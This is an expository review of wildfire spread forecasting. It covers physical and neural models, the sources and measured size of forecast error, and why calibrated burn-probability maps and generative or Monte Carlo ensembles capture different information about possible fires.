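# Why single forecasts of wildfire spread hide the range of outcomes, and what generative models add

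## How fire spread is forecast and why the outcome is uncertain

Wildfire spread forecasts estimate where a fire will go over the next hours or days and how fast it will get there. Fire agencies use them to place crews, close roads and order evacuations. Much of the science concerns the rate of spread, which is the speed at which the front of the fire advances. C. E. Van Wagner, a Canadian fire researcher, wrote in 1985 that the practical core of the subject might be to give whoever is in charge at a new fire "a decent estimate" of its speed. Cruz and Alexander (2013) quote him at the start of *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, a review of how good such estimates have been.

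### What goes into a forecast and what comes out

A forecast starts from the fire's current perimeter, the outline of the area already burned. It also needs the wind, which tilts flames onto unburned vegetation, and the temperature and relative humidity, which govern how dry the dead grass and twigs are. It needs the slope because a fire climbing a hill heats the vegetation above it. Finally, it needs a map of the fuel, meaning vegetation that can burn. Fuel maps usually assign each patch of land to one of a small number of standard types, called "fuel models", instead of describing the actual plants. Each fuel model has fixed properties, such as weight per area, depth and particle size.

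The neural network in Shaddy, Qin and colleagues' *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) forecasts fire spread over a square 3.2 km on a side, divided into 128 by 128 cells, each 25 m wide. It takes in twenty numbers for each cell: whether the cell has burned, two components of the wind, temperature, humidity, ground height, and fourteen yes-or-no entries for the type of fuel. For each cell, it predicts the arrival time, which is when the fire first reaches that cell within the next three hours.

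Other forecasts give a perimeter for a chosen hour, or a burn map that marks each cell as burned or unburned at that hour. Arrival times determine both. If $\tau(s)$ is the arrival time at cell $s$, the area burned by hour $t$ is the set of cells with $\tau(s) \le t$, and the perimeter is the edge of that set. A single burn map does not determine arrival times, since a map for 6 p.m. looks the same whether the fire reached a village at noon or at 5:50 p.m.

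### The main kinds of model

The oldest kind still in wide use rests on an equation that Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service published in 1972. Andrews (2018), in *The Rothermel Surface Fire Spread Model and Associated Developments*, describes it as a heat source divided by a heat sink:

$$R = \frac{I_R\,\xi\,(1+\phi_w+\phi_s)}{\rho_b\,\varepsilon\,Q_{ig}}$$

Here $R$ is the rate of spread. In the numerator, $I_R$ is the heat that the burning fuel releases per unit of area and time, $\xi$ is the share of that heat that reaches the fuel ahead, and $\phi_w$ and $\phi_s$ are the increases due to wind and slope. In the denominator, $\rho_b$ is the density of the fuel bed, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of it that must be heated before it ignites, and $Q_{ig}$ is the heat needed to ignite a unit mass of fuel. Moisture slows the fire by lowering $I_R$ and raising $Q_{ig}$. Rothermel fitted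 the equation to wind-tunnel fires in artificial fuel beds and to data from Australian grass fires. It assumes a straight flame front in uniform fuel within about two metres of the ground, so it does not cover fire in the treetops.

The equation gives the fire's speed in one direction, and a perimeter simulator uses it to map the fire's spread. FARSITE, a widely used American program, treats each point on the perimeter as the start of a small elliptical fire stretched along the wind and slope. The outer edge of all the ellipses becomes the next perimeter. FARSITE adds separate equations for fire that climbs into the tree crowns. With its option for wind-carried embers switched off, it is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same forecast.

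Cellular automata are simpler and usually include randomness by design. They divide the land into square cells, each of which is unburnable, not yet lit, burning or burned out. At every time step, a burning cell may light any of its eight neighbours, with a probability that depends on vegetation, slope and wind. The program uses a random draw to decide whether each neighbour lights, so two runs from the same ignition can end differently. Yu, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction*, cite one automaton that matched the growth of a 2012 fire in the Algarve and another, PROPAGATOR, that simulated several Mediterranean fires with little computing time. Automata of this sort do not simulate the air itself.

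That omission matters because a big fire makes its own wind, as hot air rises over it and pulls in air from the sides. Coupled models compute fire and atmosphere together. WRF-SFIRE joins a standard weather model, WRF, to a fire component, so that wind drives the fire and heat from the fire changes the wind. It still gets the fire's speed from Rothermel's equation. The runs that Shaddy and colleagues later turned into training data covered a 30 km square, with a 1 km grid and 40 vertical levels for the air and a 25 m grid for the fire. FIRETEC, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, computes burning and airflow in and above the vegetation from physics instead of using a rate-of-spread equation. Linn, Reisner and colleagues (2002) presented it as a way to study complex fires and said that it does not replace other kinds of model. All coupled models take a lot of computing, so it is hard to run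 one many times while a fire is burning.

Neural networks fit a forecast to examples. Some train on satellite records of past fires. Others, called emulators, imitate a simulator using less computation. An emulator reproduces the simulator's faults. One trained on WRF-SFIRE reproduces Rothermel's assumptions, and Shaddy and colleagues point out that several earlier networks were trained on simulations with no feedback between fire and weather. Yu and colleagues, like Shaddy and colleagues, describe most existing fire networks as deterministic. Both groups were proposing an alternative, a generative model, which draws a different plausible outcome each time it runs on the same input.

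An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same fire, and each forecast is a member. A forecaster can build one by running a simulator repeatedly with varied inputs, or by drawing repeatedly from a generative model. The share of members in which a cell burns by a given time estimates that cell's burn probability. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that cells burn about as often as predicted. For example, about 30% of the cells given a 30% chance of burning should burn. Fire modellers also use "calibration" to mean tuning a simulator's settings to past fires.

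### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty in a fire spread forecast comes from wrong inputs. The wind forecast may be off, the fuel map may show grass where shrubs have grown in, or the fire may have started a kilometre from the reported place. In *An Uncertainty Analysis of Wildfire Modeling*, Riley and Thompson (2017) classified the uncertainties in the models that US agencies use. For a fire already burning, they found that most of the sources they listed were in the inputs, though they note that this count doesn't measure how large the uncertainties are.

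Other inputs are missing altogether, most obviously firefighting. Crews cut lines, light backfires and drop retardant, but according to Riley and Thompson, the operational models cannot represent crews and equipment directly. An analyst can use judgement to draw in a known or expected fire line as a barrier. Little data exists on how suppression changes the growth of a large fire that has already escaped.

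The model itself also introduces errors. It applies an equation for uniform fuel to patchy ground, with coefficients that depend on the experiments used to derive them. Although the equation has long been in use, the physics is not fully settled. Riley and Thompson report that radiant heat is insufficient to ignite fine fuels, and that direct contact with flames, moved by unstable hot air, is the more likely mechanism. They write that researchers widely consider current spread models accurate "within a factor of two or three".

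Finally, chance affects how the fire itself spreads. Gusts come and go, and embers fly ahead of the front and start new fires, a process called spotting. An ember can carry a fire over a river or motorway that would have stopped the front, and the fire then develops very differently from one that stopped there. *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis for turbulence and fire-spotting effects* (2018) treats turbulence and spotting as random processes that operational spread models still need to include, and describes both as poorly understood.

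These sources of uncertainty are usually divided into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and can be reduced with better data or models, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is variability in the process itself and cannot. Uncertainty about fuel maps, ignition points and spread equations is epistemic, while uncertainty about gusts and embers is aleatoric. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) estimated both for forecasts one to ten days ahead and found that aleatoric uncertainty grew with lead time while epistemic uncertainty stayed about level. However, those forecasts were of fire danger, not the spread of a particular fire.

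The split between irreducible (aleatoric) and reducible (epistemic) uncertainty depends on which inputs the forecast uses. *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (2026) compares many versions of one network, counting the average uncertainty within each version as aleatoric and the disagreement between versions as epistemic. Both figures hold only for a fixed list of inputs. If that list omits a relevant variable, the variable's effect counts as aleatoric, even if it would have been easy to measure.

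The network of Shaddy and colleagues is a clear case. WRF-SFIRE's state includes fuel moisture and the air at many heights, and the network's twenty inputs leave these out. Two simulated fires can therefore match on every input and still spread differently. Let $Y$ be the arrival time at one house, $X$ the inputs the network has, and $Z$ the fuel moisture it lacks. The variance of the arrival time among fires with the same inputs splits in two:

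$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)\mid X\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z]\mid X\big)$$

The last term is the part due to differences in moisture. The network as built cannot reduce it, but adding a moisture layer to the inputs would remove it, leaving only the variation among fires that match in moisture as well as in the other inputs. The same is true of gusts in principle. A physical simulator started twice from exactly the same air produces the same fire, so turbulence counts as chance only because no instrument measures the air finely enough.

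This also limits what sampling can cover. An emulator that draws many outcomes for one input reproduces the variation in its training simulations caused by inputs it was not given. It does not account for errors in the wind forecast or systematic errors in the simulator. A forecaster who wants the ensemble to reflect those errors has to add them by other means.

### How large the errors are

The review by Cruz and Alexander is still the broadest measurement of error in single forecasts. They collected 49 sets of outdoor fires, 1,278 fires in all, for which observed rates of spread had been compared with a model's predictions. They left out laboratory fires, sets of five fires or fewer, and any data used to build the model under test. Thirty of the 49 comparisons used Rothermel's equation. For each set they computed the mean absolute percent error, which is the average gap between prediction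 and observation as a percentage of the observation.

That error ran from 20% in the best set to 310% in the worst, and 25 of the 49 sets fell between 51 and 75%. Only 35 predictions, or 3%, came within 2.5% of the observed speed. Models predicted too slow a fire in 64% of cases, by an average of 49%. With that shortfall, a map would show a front that actually travels 6 km as travelling about 3 km. Cruz and Alexander proposed an error of 35% as a reasonable standard for a good model with accurate inputs, and eight of the 49 sets met it.

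Most of these fires were instrumented experiments, and 204 were wildfires. The review's text puts the average error for wildfire-only sets at 33 to 59%, but its list of individual studies does not quite match. Of the seven wildfire-only sets listed, six have errors between 42 and 59%, and one, of twelve shrubland fires, has an error of 125%. The only two models tested separately on experimental fires and wildfires give a fairer idea of how field conditions affect error. The models' own developers ran most of these tests, though on fires not used to build the models. A crown-fire model had an error of 26% on experimental crown fires and 46 and 52% on two sets of wildfires. A eucalypt forest model's error rose from 35% on experimental fires to 54% on wildfires. The wildfire records rest on broad assumptions about fuel and wind, so part of the increase is probably due to bad input data, and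 some may be due to bad observations.

Cruz and Alexander give a rough minimum for forecast error from laboratory work, where repeated fires in matched fuel beds under constant conditions still varied by as much as 20% either way. The minimum must be higher outdoors. In shrubland runs of 200 to 400 m, the fastest spread was between 1.8 and 5.9 times the average. Some of this variation evens out over time, and forecasts for runs of 15 to 30 minutes, based on average wind, have done better than forecasts for one to three minutes. But only variations in speed even out this way, so forecasting over a longer period does not remove the error when an ember carries the fire across a motorway.

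The figures above are for speed along a line. To test simulated maps of whole fires, Benali, Ervilha and colleagues (2016), in *Deciphering the impact of uncertainty on the accuracy of large wildfire spread*, used FARSITE to simulate eight Portuguese wildfires from 2003 to 2005, each larger than 13,000 hectares. They compared the results with satellite detections of burning ground, made about four times a day. For each fire, they measured the median distance from a detection to the nearest simulated cell burning at that moment. They then estimated the likely error in each input, for instance by comparing two independent sets of simulated winds, and reran the simulations with errors of that size in one input at a time.

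| Input varied | Change in mismatch, 95% range |
|---|---|
| Fuel type assigned to each kind of land | −100% to +102% |
| Wind speed | −43% to +99% |
| Wind direction | −29% to +97% |
| Place of ignition | −59% to +43% |
| Time of ignition | −42% to +49% |

A change of −100% means the simulation matches the satellite perfectly, and +100% means its error doubles, so the choice of fuel type alone could either eliminate a simulation's original error or double it. Air temperature and dead-fuel moisture had little effect, though for moisture this is partly because FARSITE recalculated it from three days of weather before each fire began.

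The negative numbers are easy to misread because FARSITE made these fires grow too slowly, so any error that sped them up, such as starting the fire too early, tended to offset this and improve the score. The figures therefore measure how strongly the map depends on each input, but are a poor guide to how accurate the inputs were. The study also left out embers and firefighting, and because it varied one input at a time, it cannot show what happens when several are wrong together.

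In a follow-up, *Fire spread predictions*, Benali, Sa and colleagues (2017) tuned FARSITE's parameters on large past fires in Portugal and found that better settings could offset errors in wind, ignition location and fuel type. Tuning is sensible for an agency that cannot afford better data, and it works on errors that recur, such as wind data that usually run low. But a fixed setting cannot correct a wind forecast that is too high one day and too low the next, and the tuned program still returns only one map.

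Neither Portuguese study isolates chance. *Sensitivity of Grass Fires Burning in Marginal Conditions to Atmospheric Turbulence* (Jonko, Yedinak and colleagues, 2021) is the cleanest attempt to do so. It used FIRETEC to simulate fires in perfectly uniform grass, with the same average weather in every run and only the turbulence in the air varying. There were 45 core runs, 20 more that varied only the state of the air at the start, and 20 that varied only the air flowing in at the edges, each covering ten minutes. The burned area ranged from 2,212 square metres, in a fire that nearly died, to 11,236 square metres, a factor of five. Most of the difference came from the air at the start, with a smaller contribution from the inflow during the first 30 seconds.

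These were small simulated fires in conditions where grass barely burns. Yedinak (2020) said in a seminar that the fires became less predictable as conditions grew more marginal, so a grass fire in a strong dry wind should vary less from turbulence alone. The factor of five is best read as showing how much chance can affect a fire near the threshold of burning. No comparable number exists for large wildfires in severe fire weather.

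Agencies mostly use fire spread forecasts that don't include an estimate of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo-based ensemble method for prediction of grassland fire spread* (2010) describes the operational routine as one "best-guess" forecast, made from the best estimate of conditions and with no error component, and reports that users who want a margin of error estimate it from their own experience.

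## Working out what a single forecast leaves out

The argument for generative models starts with the criticism that most neural networks for predicting fire spread are deterministic. Yu and colleagues argue that small changes in conditions can lead to very different outcomes, so a model that returns a single forecast cannot represent this variability.

In *Generative AI for Predicting 2D and 3D Wildfire Spread*, Xu, Zlatanova and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of convolutional and recurrent networks, the usual tools for images and sequences. These networks "typically produce deterministic outputs" and are poor at quantifying uncertainty. In their comparison, generative models are probabilistic by design and can simulate scenarios, unlike ordinary deep learning models.

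Xu and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they say they inferred these advantages from how the models are designed. The fire studies they found give little direct support. Two of the seven studies on fire spread and behaviour used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make examples that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Both used them to create extra training records for ordinary classifiers. A third study generated simulated fires to train a different model. The other four used transformers, and Xu and colleagues concede that three of those are not generative in the usual sense. A transformer is a way of building a network, and one that outputs a single fire map per input is as deterministic as a convolutional network.

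In *Wildfire Spread Scenarios*, Gerard and Sullivan (2026) criticize methods in the fire literature for predicting "the most likely outcome or an average of the possible futures". These two kinds of forecast leave out different things.

### Three forecasts under one name

At least three kinds of wildfire forecast are called "deterministic": a simulated fire perimeter, a neural network's map of values between 0 and 1, and the yes-or-no map made by applying a threshold to those values.

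A single run of FARSITE with embers switched off gives the perimeter of one possible fire, the one that would occur if the best-guess wind, fuel and ignition point and the model's equations were all correct. It doesn't show what else could happen, and it may not be the average fire either. Where the rate of spread rises more than in proportion to wind speed, a run at the average wind speed covers less ground than the average of runs at many wind speeds.

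The network's map is also deterministic, since running the network again on the same inputs gives the same map, but its values may still be probabilities. Funk (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction*, calls existing fire networks "largely deterministic" and then says their task is to produce a "probabilistic fire spread map" for the next day. Both descriptions are right. The argument against deterministic models is strong for the simulated perimeter and the cut map, but it needs more care for the uncut map, because what the map's values mean depends on how the network was trained.

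### What squared error teaches a network

Training adjusts a network until its average error on past fires is small, and a common measure of error is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Let $Y$ be an outcome, such as the burned area or whether one cell burns. Let $X$ be the inputs, and let $m=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ be the average outcome among all fires with those inputs. For any forecast $f$,

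$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\mid X\big]=(f-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X).$$

Squaring $Y-f=(Y-m)+(m-f)$ and averaging gives the conditional variance of $Y$ plus $(m-f)^2$, since the cross term averages to zero because $Y-m$ does. The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the average squared error is smallest at $f=m$, the conditional mean.

For a single cell, $Y$ is 1 if the cell burns, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 if it does not. The conditional mean is then $p$ itself, and the expected error is

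$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

If a cell has a 30% chance of burning, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0 ("no") and 0.70 for a forecast of 1 ("yes"). The training data contain no probabilities, only whether fire reached each cell. But if 30% of the cells with the same inputs burned, the single value that minimizes the error across them is 0.3.

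Cross-entropy, the other common measure, is also lowest on average when the forecast $f$ equals the true probability $p$. Its expected value is $-p\log f-(1-p)\log(1-f)$, and its slope, $(f-p)/\big(f(1-f)\big)$, is zero only at $f=p$. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), a study of networks that label each point of an image, states the result for groups of points that a network cannot tell apart. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output for each group equals the share of its points that are positive, so the outputs are calibrated.

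So training a network in either of these ways pushes its output toward burn probability. Yu and colleagues trained their "deterministic" baseline with squared error on single runs of a cellular automaton, then tested it against the average of many runs from the same state, which is the burn probability. Because the training already pushed the baseline toward the quantity it was tested on, something else must explain why it did clearly worse than their diffusion model.

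Kang and Kim (2025), in *Probabilistic Wildfire Spread Prediction Using an Autoregressive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, treat the conditional mean as a defect. They write that squared error makes a network output the average of all the fires that could follow, which looks smooth and blurry. Their squared-error baseline drew perimeters that became rounder between 4 and 12 hours, as a mean should when the possible fires grow more different from one another. The blur is a fault if the user wants a realistic picture of a fire, but the same average estimates the chance that a particular house will burn.

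### When the values are not probabilities

The derivation assumes plain squared error or plain cross-entropy, but developers often train fire networks on other losses. Burning cells are rare, so a network can get a low average error by predicting almost no fire. To counter this, developers add Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted and actual fire. *Beyond scalar losses* shows that Dice loss pushes every predicted value towards 0 or 1. Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations*, trained their main network on half cross-entropy and half Dice.

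*Spatio-Temporal Wildfire Spread Prediction in Canada using a Video Swin-Hybrid-U-Net* (2026) uses the same equal mixture, but its cross-entropy also gives burning cells extra weight. That distorts the values in a predictable way. If a burning cell counts $w$ times as much as an unburned one, weighted cross-entropy alone is smallest at

$$f=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With a weight of ten on burned cells, a cell with a 10% chance of burning gets a value of 0.53. Anyone who knows the weight can convert this back to 10%. Dice loss has no such simple correction. Absolute error is worse still because its expected value, $p+f(1-2p)$, is linear in the forecast $f$, where $p$ is the chance of burning. The best forecast is therefore 0 for every cell with less than a 50% chance of burning and 1 for every cell with more.

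The values should therefore be checked against real fires before anyone uses them as probabilities. Esparza, Ayanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction*, did this for five kinds of network on American satellite data with 1 km cells. They grouped cells by predicted value and measured the average gap between that value and the share of cells on fire the next day. The gap ranged from 0.023 to 0.034. A map of zeros would have a smaller gap, about 0.01 if the test fires are typical, because only about 1% of cells in the benchmark are on fire. Values that are too low can contribute no more than that 0.01, so most of the gap must come from cells given too high a chance of fire.

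Averaging several networks, as Esparza and colleagues and Funk both do, produces another map of the same kind. Funk also used the disagreement among three networks as a measure of uncertainty, but this is different from the uncertainty in the fire. If all three give a cell a value of 0.5, their disagreement is zero even though the cell is as likely to burn as not. Within roughly 1.4 km of the real fires, disagreement was higher for a wrongly classified cell than for a correctly classified one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

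Even a correct burn probability depends on what the forecaster allowed to vary. Lawenda and colleagues define it as the share of 10,584 simulated fires that reach a cell. Those fires combine 441 ignition points, three wind speeds and eight wind directions, all counted equally. The probability therefore measures how often each part of the district burns across those fires, not the chance that today's fire, with a known ignition point and a west wind forecast, will reach a given street.

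### What cutting the map throws away

Cutting a burn-probability map at 0.5 marks the cells that are more likely than not to burn, and in some cases those cells form the single most likely fire. Gerard and Sullivan simulated fires in which each starting state has eight possible futures, one for each of eight wind directions, and the forecasting network is not given the wind direction. Each direction is twice as likely as the one before, so the most likely has a probability of 128/255, or 50.2%. Cells that burn under that wind therefore have a burn probability above 0.5, and all other cells have at most 49.8%. A perfect burn-probability map cut at 0.5 would show exactly the fire that the most likely wind produces and leave out the other seven outcomes, which together happen almost half the time.

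Suppose instead that the fire is equally likely to spread in any of three directions. If the three burned areas do not overlap, each cell that could newly burn has a probability of one third, and the cut map shows no growth even though the fire is certain to grow and only its direction is uncertain.

The threshold for marking a cell as fire need not be 0.5. Esparza and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the F1 score on their training and validation data. F1 is twice the number of correctly marked cells, divided by the number of marked cells plus the number of cells that burned. Marking one more cell with burn probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. Their networks reach an F1 of about 0.4, so if the predicted probabilities were accurate, the best threshold would be about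 0.2. A cell marked as fire on such a map may have only a one-in-five chance of burning, so the mark does not mean that the cell will probably burn.

Both thresholds may suit some purpose. But the uncut map has the information needed to choose one, and the cut map does not.

### Two roads

The uncut map still leaves something out, as an invented example shows. A town has one road north and one road south, and a fire is burning nearby. With probability 0.6, the wind takes the fire north, where it burns 600 ha and blocks the north road. With probability 0.4, the wind takes it south, where it burns 1,500 ha and blocks the south road. The two burned areas do not overlap.

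A perfect burn-probability map gives 0.6 to every cell in the northern area and 0.4 to every cell in the southern one. The mean burned area is $0.6\times600+0.4\times1{,}500=960$ ha, a size that never occurs. The table compares the full distribution with two ways of using the map. One assumes that each cell burns independently of the others. The other predicts that only cells with a probability above 0.5 burn.

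| Question | Full distribution | Map, cells independent | Map cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean burned area | 960 ha | 960 ha | 600 ha |
| Chance of more than 1,000 ha | 0.4 | about 0.04 | shown as no |
| North road cut | 0.6 | 0.6 | shown as yes |
| South road cut | 0.4 | 0.4 | shown as no |
| Both roads cut | 0 | 0.24 | shown as no |
| At least one road cut | 1 | 0.76 | shown as yes |

The burn map gives the correct probability that each road, taken alone, will burn. It also gives the correct mean burned area, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the parts depend on one another. The same is true of the expected number of houses lost or length of power line burned.

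The map cannot give the chance that the fire cuts both roads. In this example the fire goes one way or the other, so the town always keeps a road. Multiplying the two probabilities, 0.6 for the north road and 0.4 for the south, as if the two events were independent, gives a 24% chance that the town is cut off. That figure could lead an incident commander to order an early evacuation that nobody needs. The same two probabilities are compatible with any chance from 0, as here, to 0.4, which would be the case if every fire that cut the south road also cut the north one. Narrowing that range requires the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of whole fire maps, including which cells burn together.

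Estimates of fire size from the burn map go wrong in the same way. Suppose the cells are 1 ha each and burn independently. The total burned area then has a standard deviation of about 22 ha, so nearly every draw falls close to 960 ha. The real standard deviation is 441 ha. Independent draws would also look nothing like a fire, because each would burn a random 60% of the northern cells and a random 40% of the southern ones. Someone planning crews for the worst likely day needs to know about the 1,500 ha fire, which the burn map doesn't show as a separate outcome.

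### Which decisions need the joint distribution

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) studies this gap for predictions in general. In one example, two forecasters both give a coin a one-third chance of landing tails. One thinks each toss is independent, and the other thinks the coin always lands the same way. Scores based on single tosses can't distinguish them, but the first forecaster puts the chance of ten tails in a row at about 1 in 59,000, and the second puts it at 1 in 3. The same difference matters when forecasting whether a fire will burn all ten houses along a ridge. The second forecaster's assumption is usually closer to how fire behaves, because neighboring houses tend to burn or survive together.

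In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a stranger and wants the stranger to like at least one. Each film in one pair has a 62% chance of pleasing the stranger, and each film in the other pair has a 50% chance. The second pair is the better choice because there are two types of viewer and it contains one film for each. It almost never fails, while the first pair, which choosing film by film would favour, fails more than 10% of the time. Similarly, the two evacuation routes that are safest individually may be a worse choice than two that no single fire can cut at the same time.

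Wen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much is lost by acting on an approximate joint distribution instead of the correct one. For any decision whose payoff is scaled from 0 to 1 and depends only on the outcomes the distribution covers, the average loss is at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Accurate marginals do not give this guarantee. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that predictions with the best possible marginal score can lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

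These cases are constructed, and many fire decisions concern only one place. Whether to wet down a substation or move one farm's cattle depends on the probability that that place will burn, which a good deterministic network can estimate.

A single mean arrival time is a poor forecast when the fire may never arrive. Kang and Kim turned arrival times into shades of grey, from 255 for the first minute to 30 for the last minute of a twelve-hour period. If unburned ground has the shade 0, a cell with an even chance of burning after one hour or not at all has a mean shade of 118, which stands for an arrival after seven hours and eighteen minutes. Planning on seven hours there would be unsafe, because the fire will arrive after one hour if it arrives at all.

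A network that isn't generative can output a cell's burn probability for hour 1, hour 2 and so on, and together these values give the whole distribution of arrival times at that cell. They don't show how arrival times at different places are related. If a convoy has to pass a junction and then a bridge before the fire reaches them, the planner needs to know how often the fire reaches both late enough for the convoy to pass in the same future.

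Drawing samples does not guarantee a good joint distribution either. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reviews forecasts of where several people will walk, which have the same problem because separate forecasts for each person can combine into scenes that contradict the joint distribution. It also warns that a model may be able to draw joint samples even though its training loss does not measure whether they are right. Kang and Kim's network has some of this weakness. Besides the adversarial term, its training includes absolute error and Dice loss, which both favor one committed map over a spread of different ones.

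### Averaged maps as inputs

Many neural networks forecast fire spread one short step at a time, using each result as the input for the next step. This works only if each intermediate result represents a single possible fire rather than an average of several.

Kang and Kim's network draws five fires at each four-hour step, averages them cell by cell and uses the average as input for the next step. They say that averaging makes the forecast more stable, and they describe the averaged map as the most probable pattern of spread. In the two-road example, the average is a faint fire in the north and a fainter one in the south. No single fire could look like that, so it can't be the most probable pattern. The network was trained only on the states of single simulated fires, so its training data included no averaged maps.

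The problem would remain even if a network handled fractional values sensibly. Suppose a cell has two neighbours, each of which, if burning, independently ignites it with probability 0.5. If both neighbours burn in 60% of futures and neither burns in the rest, the cell catches fire with probability $0.6\times0.75=0.45$. In the averaged map each neighbour has the value 0.6, so each ignites the cell with probability 0.3, and the result is $1-0.7^2=0.51$. If instead exactly one neighbour burns in every future, the first in 60% and the second in 40%, the true probability is 0.50 and the averaged map gives 0.44. Adjacent cells mostly burn together, so the averaged map usually predicts too much fire, and the excess from each step carries into the next.

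Both numbers follow from the rule that the average of a function differs from the function of the average unless the function is linear. The two agree when there is only one neighbour. Fire spread is far from linear because it involves many neighbours and barriers that either hold or fail.

The forecaster can avoid this by carrying each of the five fires forward separately and averaging only at the end. Five fires over three steps take fifteen runs of the network, the same number as averaging at each step, and the forecaster also has five whole fires to look at.

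### Why cell-by-cell scores favour blur

Squared error also affects how researchers compare models, because it can penalize a forecast more for putting a feature in the wrong place than for leaving it out. Suppose a fire sends out a narrow finger of 100 cells, and a forecast shows a finger of the same size and shape but too far east, so that the two don't overlap. Its squared error is 200, from 100 burned cells it missed and 100 unburned cells it predicted would burn. A forecast with no finger has an error of 100, and one that assigns 0.5 to every cell in both places has an error of $200\times0.25=50$.

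Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1995 and 2008 and shows that the penalty is largest for small features. Misplacing a cluster of thunderstorms by 50 km carries 1,600 times the penalty of misplacing a planet-sized wave by the same distance. In a wildfire, the comparable small features are fingers and spot fires, which are often what threatens a road.

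Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much smoothing the score rewards. Let the real quantity have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with reality. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=\rho$. If the best achievable correlation is 0.6, a forecast as variable as the real weather has an error of 0.80, and one with its variations shrunk to 60% has 0.64. A network that trains on this score learns to shrink whatever it cannot predict.

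A study that scores single draws cell by cell on squared error will rank a blurred burn-probability map above even a perfect generative model of fire spread. Suppose a model draws whole fires from exactly the right distribution. A given cell burns with probability $p$ in each draw and, independently, with probability $p$ in the real fire. The expected squared error of one draw is then $2p(1-p)$, twice that of the burn-probability map. Averaging $M$ draws reduces it to $p(1-p)(1+1/M)$, which for fifty draws is 2% above the minimum. But scoring the average tests only burn probability, so a model whose cells burn in the wrong combinations can score as well as a perfect one.

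The Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, is best on average when the forecast gives each cell its true probability of burning, and the blurred map shows those probabilities. The score is misleading only when researchers use it to judge whether a model's individual fires are realistic.

A model can make sharp forecasts without showing the full range of outcomes, though arguments for generative models often treat the two as one goal. Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer rewards a forecast for shrinking its variations, and retrained GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, for about 26 GPU-days. The finest detail it could realistically represent went from 1,250 km to 160 km, but it still returns one forecast for each input. They also cite an example of the reverse, a well-calibrated weather ensemble built from 29 separately trained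 networks that each produce over-smooth forecasts. A fire network retrained in a similar way could predict a sharply defined fire across the north road without showing that the south road was also at risk.

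## Running a fire simulator many times

Fire agencies could forecast a range of outcomes long before generative models reached fire research. An analyst runs an ordinary simulator hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs and counts how often the simulated fires reach each place. This Monte Carlo method estimates probabilities from many random draws. The simulator can be deterministic, because the variety comes from the inputs.

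### From uncertain inputs to a burn-probability map

In *Generation and evaluation of an ensemble of wildland fire simulations*, Allaire, Filippi and Mallet (2020) ran many simulations of each of seven Corsican fires, using the weather forecasts available when each fire broke out.

1. Choose the uncertain inputs. They chose wind speed and direction, the moisture of dead fuel, the properties of each fuel type, the ignition point, and the times at which the fire started and stopped.
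2. Give each input a probability distribution around its best estimate. Wind direction could shift by up to 60° either way, wind speed could fall to two thirds of the forecast or rise to one and a half times it, and farmland had an even chance of burning like shrubland.
3. Draw one value at random for every input.
4. Run the simulator with those values and save the area that burns.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then divide the number of runs in which each cell burned by the total number of runs.

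Each run in step 4 simulates a whole fire, so the saved runs are a sample from the joint distribution. An analyst can estimate the chance that a fire cuts both roads out of a town by counting the runs in which it does. Step 5 discards this joint information, so an agency that keeps only the final map cannot make that estimate.

Allaire and colleagues ran 500 simulations per fire and stopped any run that took longer than 30 minutes. With 500 processor cores, all the runs for a fire would have taken less than ten minutes for six of the seven fires. For the seventh, near Ghisoni, the limit stopped 176 runs. The slowest runs are usually the ones with the largest fires, so a time limit tends to remove the more dangerous outcomes.

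### FSPro, the American system

FSPro (Fire Spread Probability) runs a fire simulator many times for large fires in the United States. It is part of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), where federal agencies analyse fires and record their decisions. *A Method for Ensemble Wildland Fire Simulation* (Finney, Grenfell and colleagues, 2010) describes its design for fires that burn for weeks, well past the range of weather forecasts, so it mainly varies the future weather.

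FSPro generates plausible weather from local records. It uses ten to twenty years of data from a nearby weather station on the energy release component, a daily index of how dry the fuel is. From these values it estimates the average for each date and how strongly a departure from average carries over into the following days. Each simulated day's value is the average for that date, plus a share of the recent departures, plus a random amount. A dry year therefore tends to stay dry in the simulations, as it does in reality.

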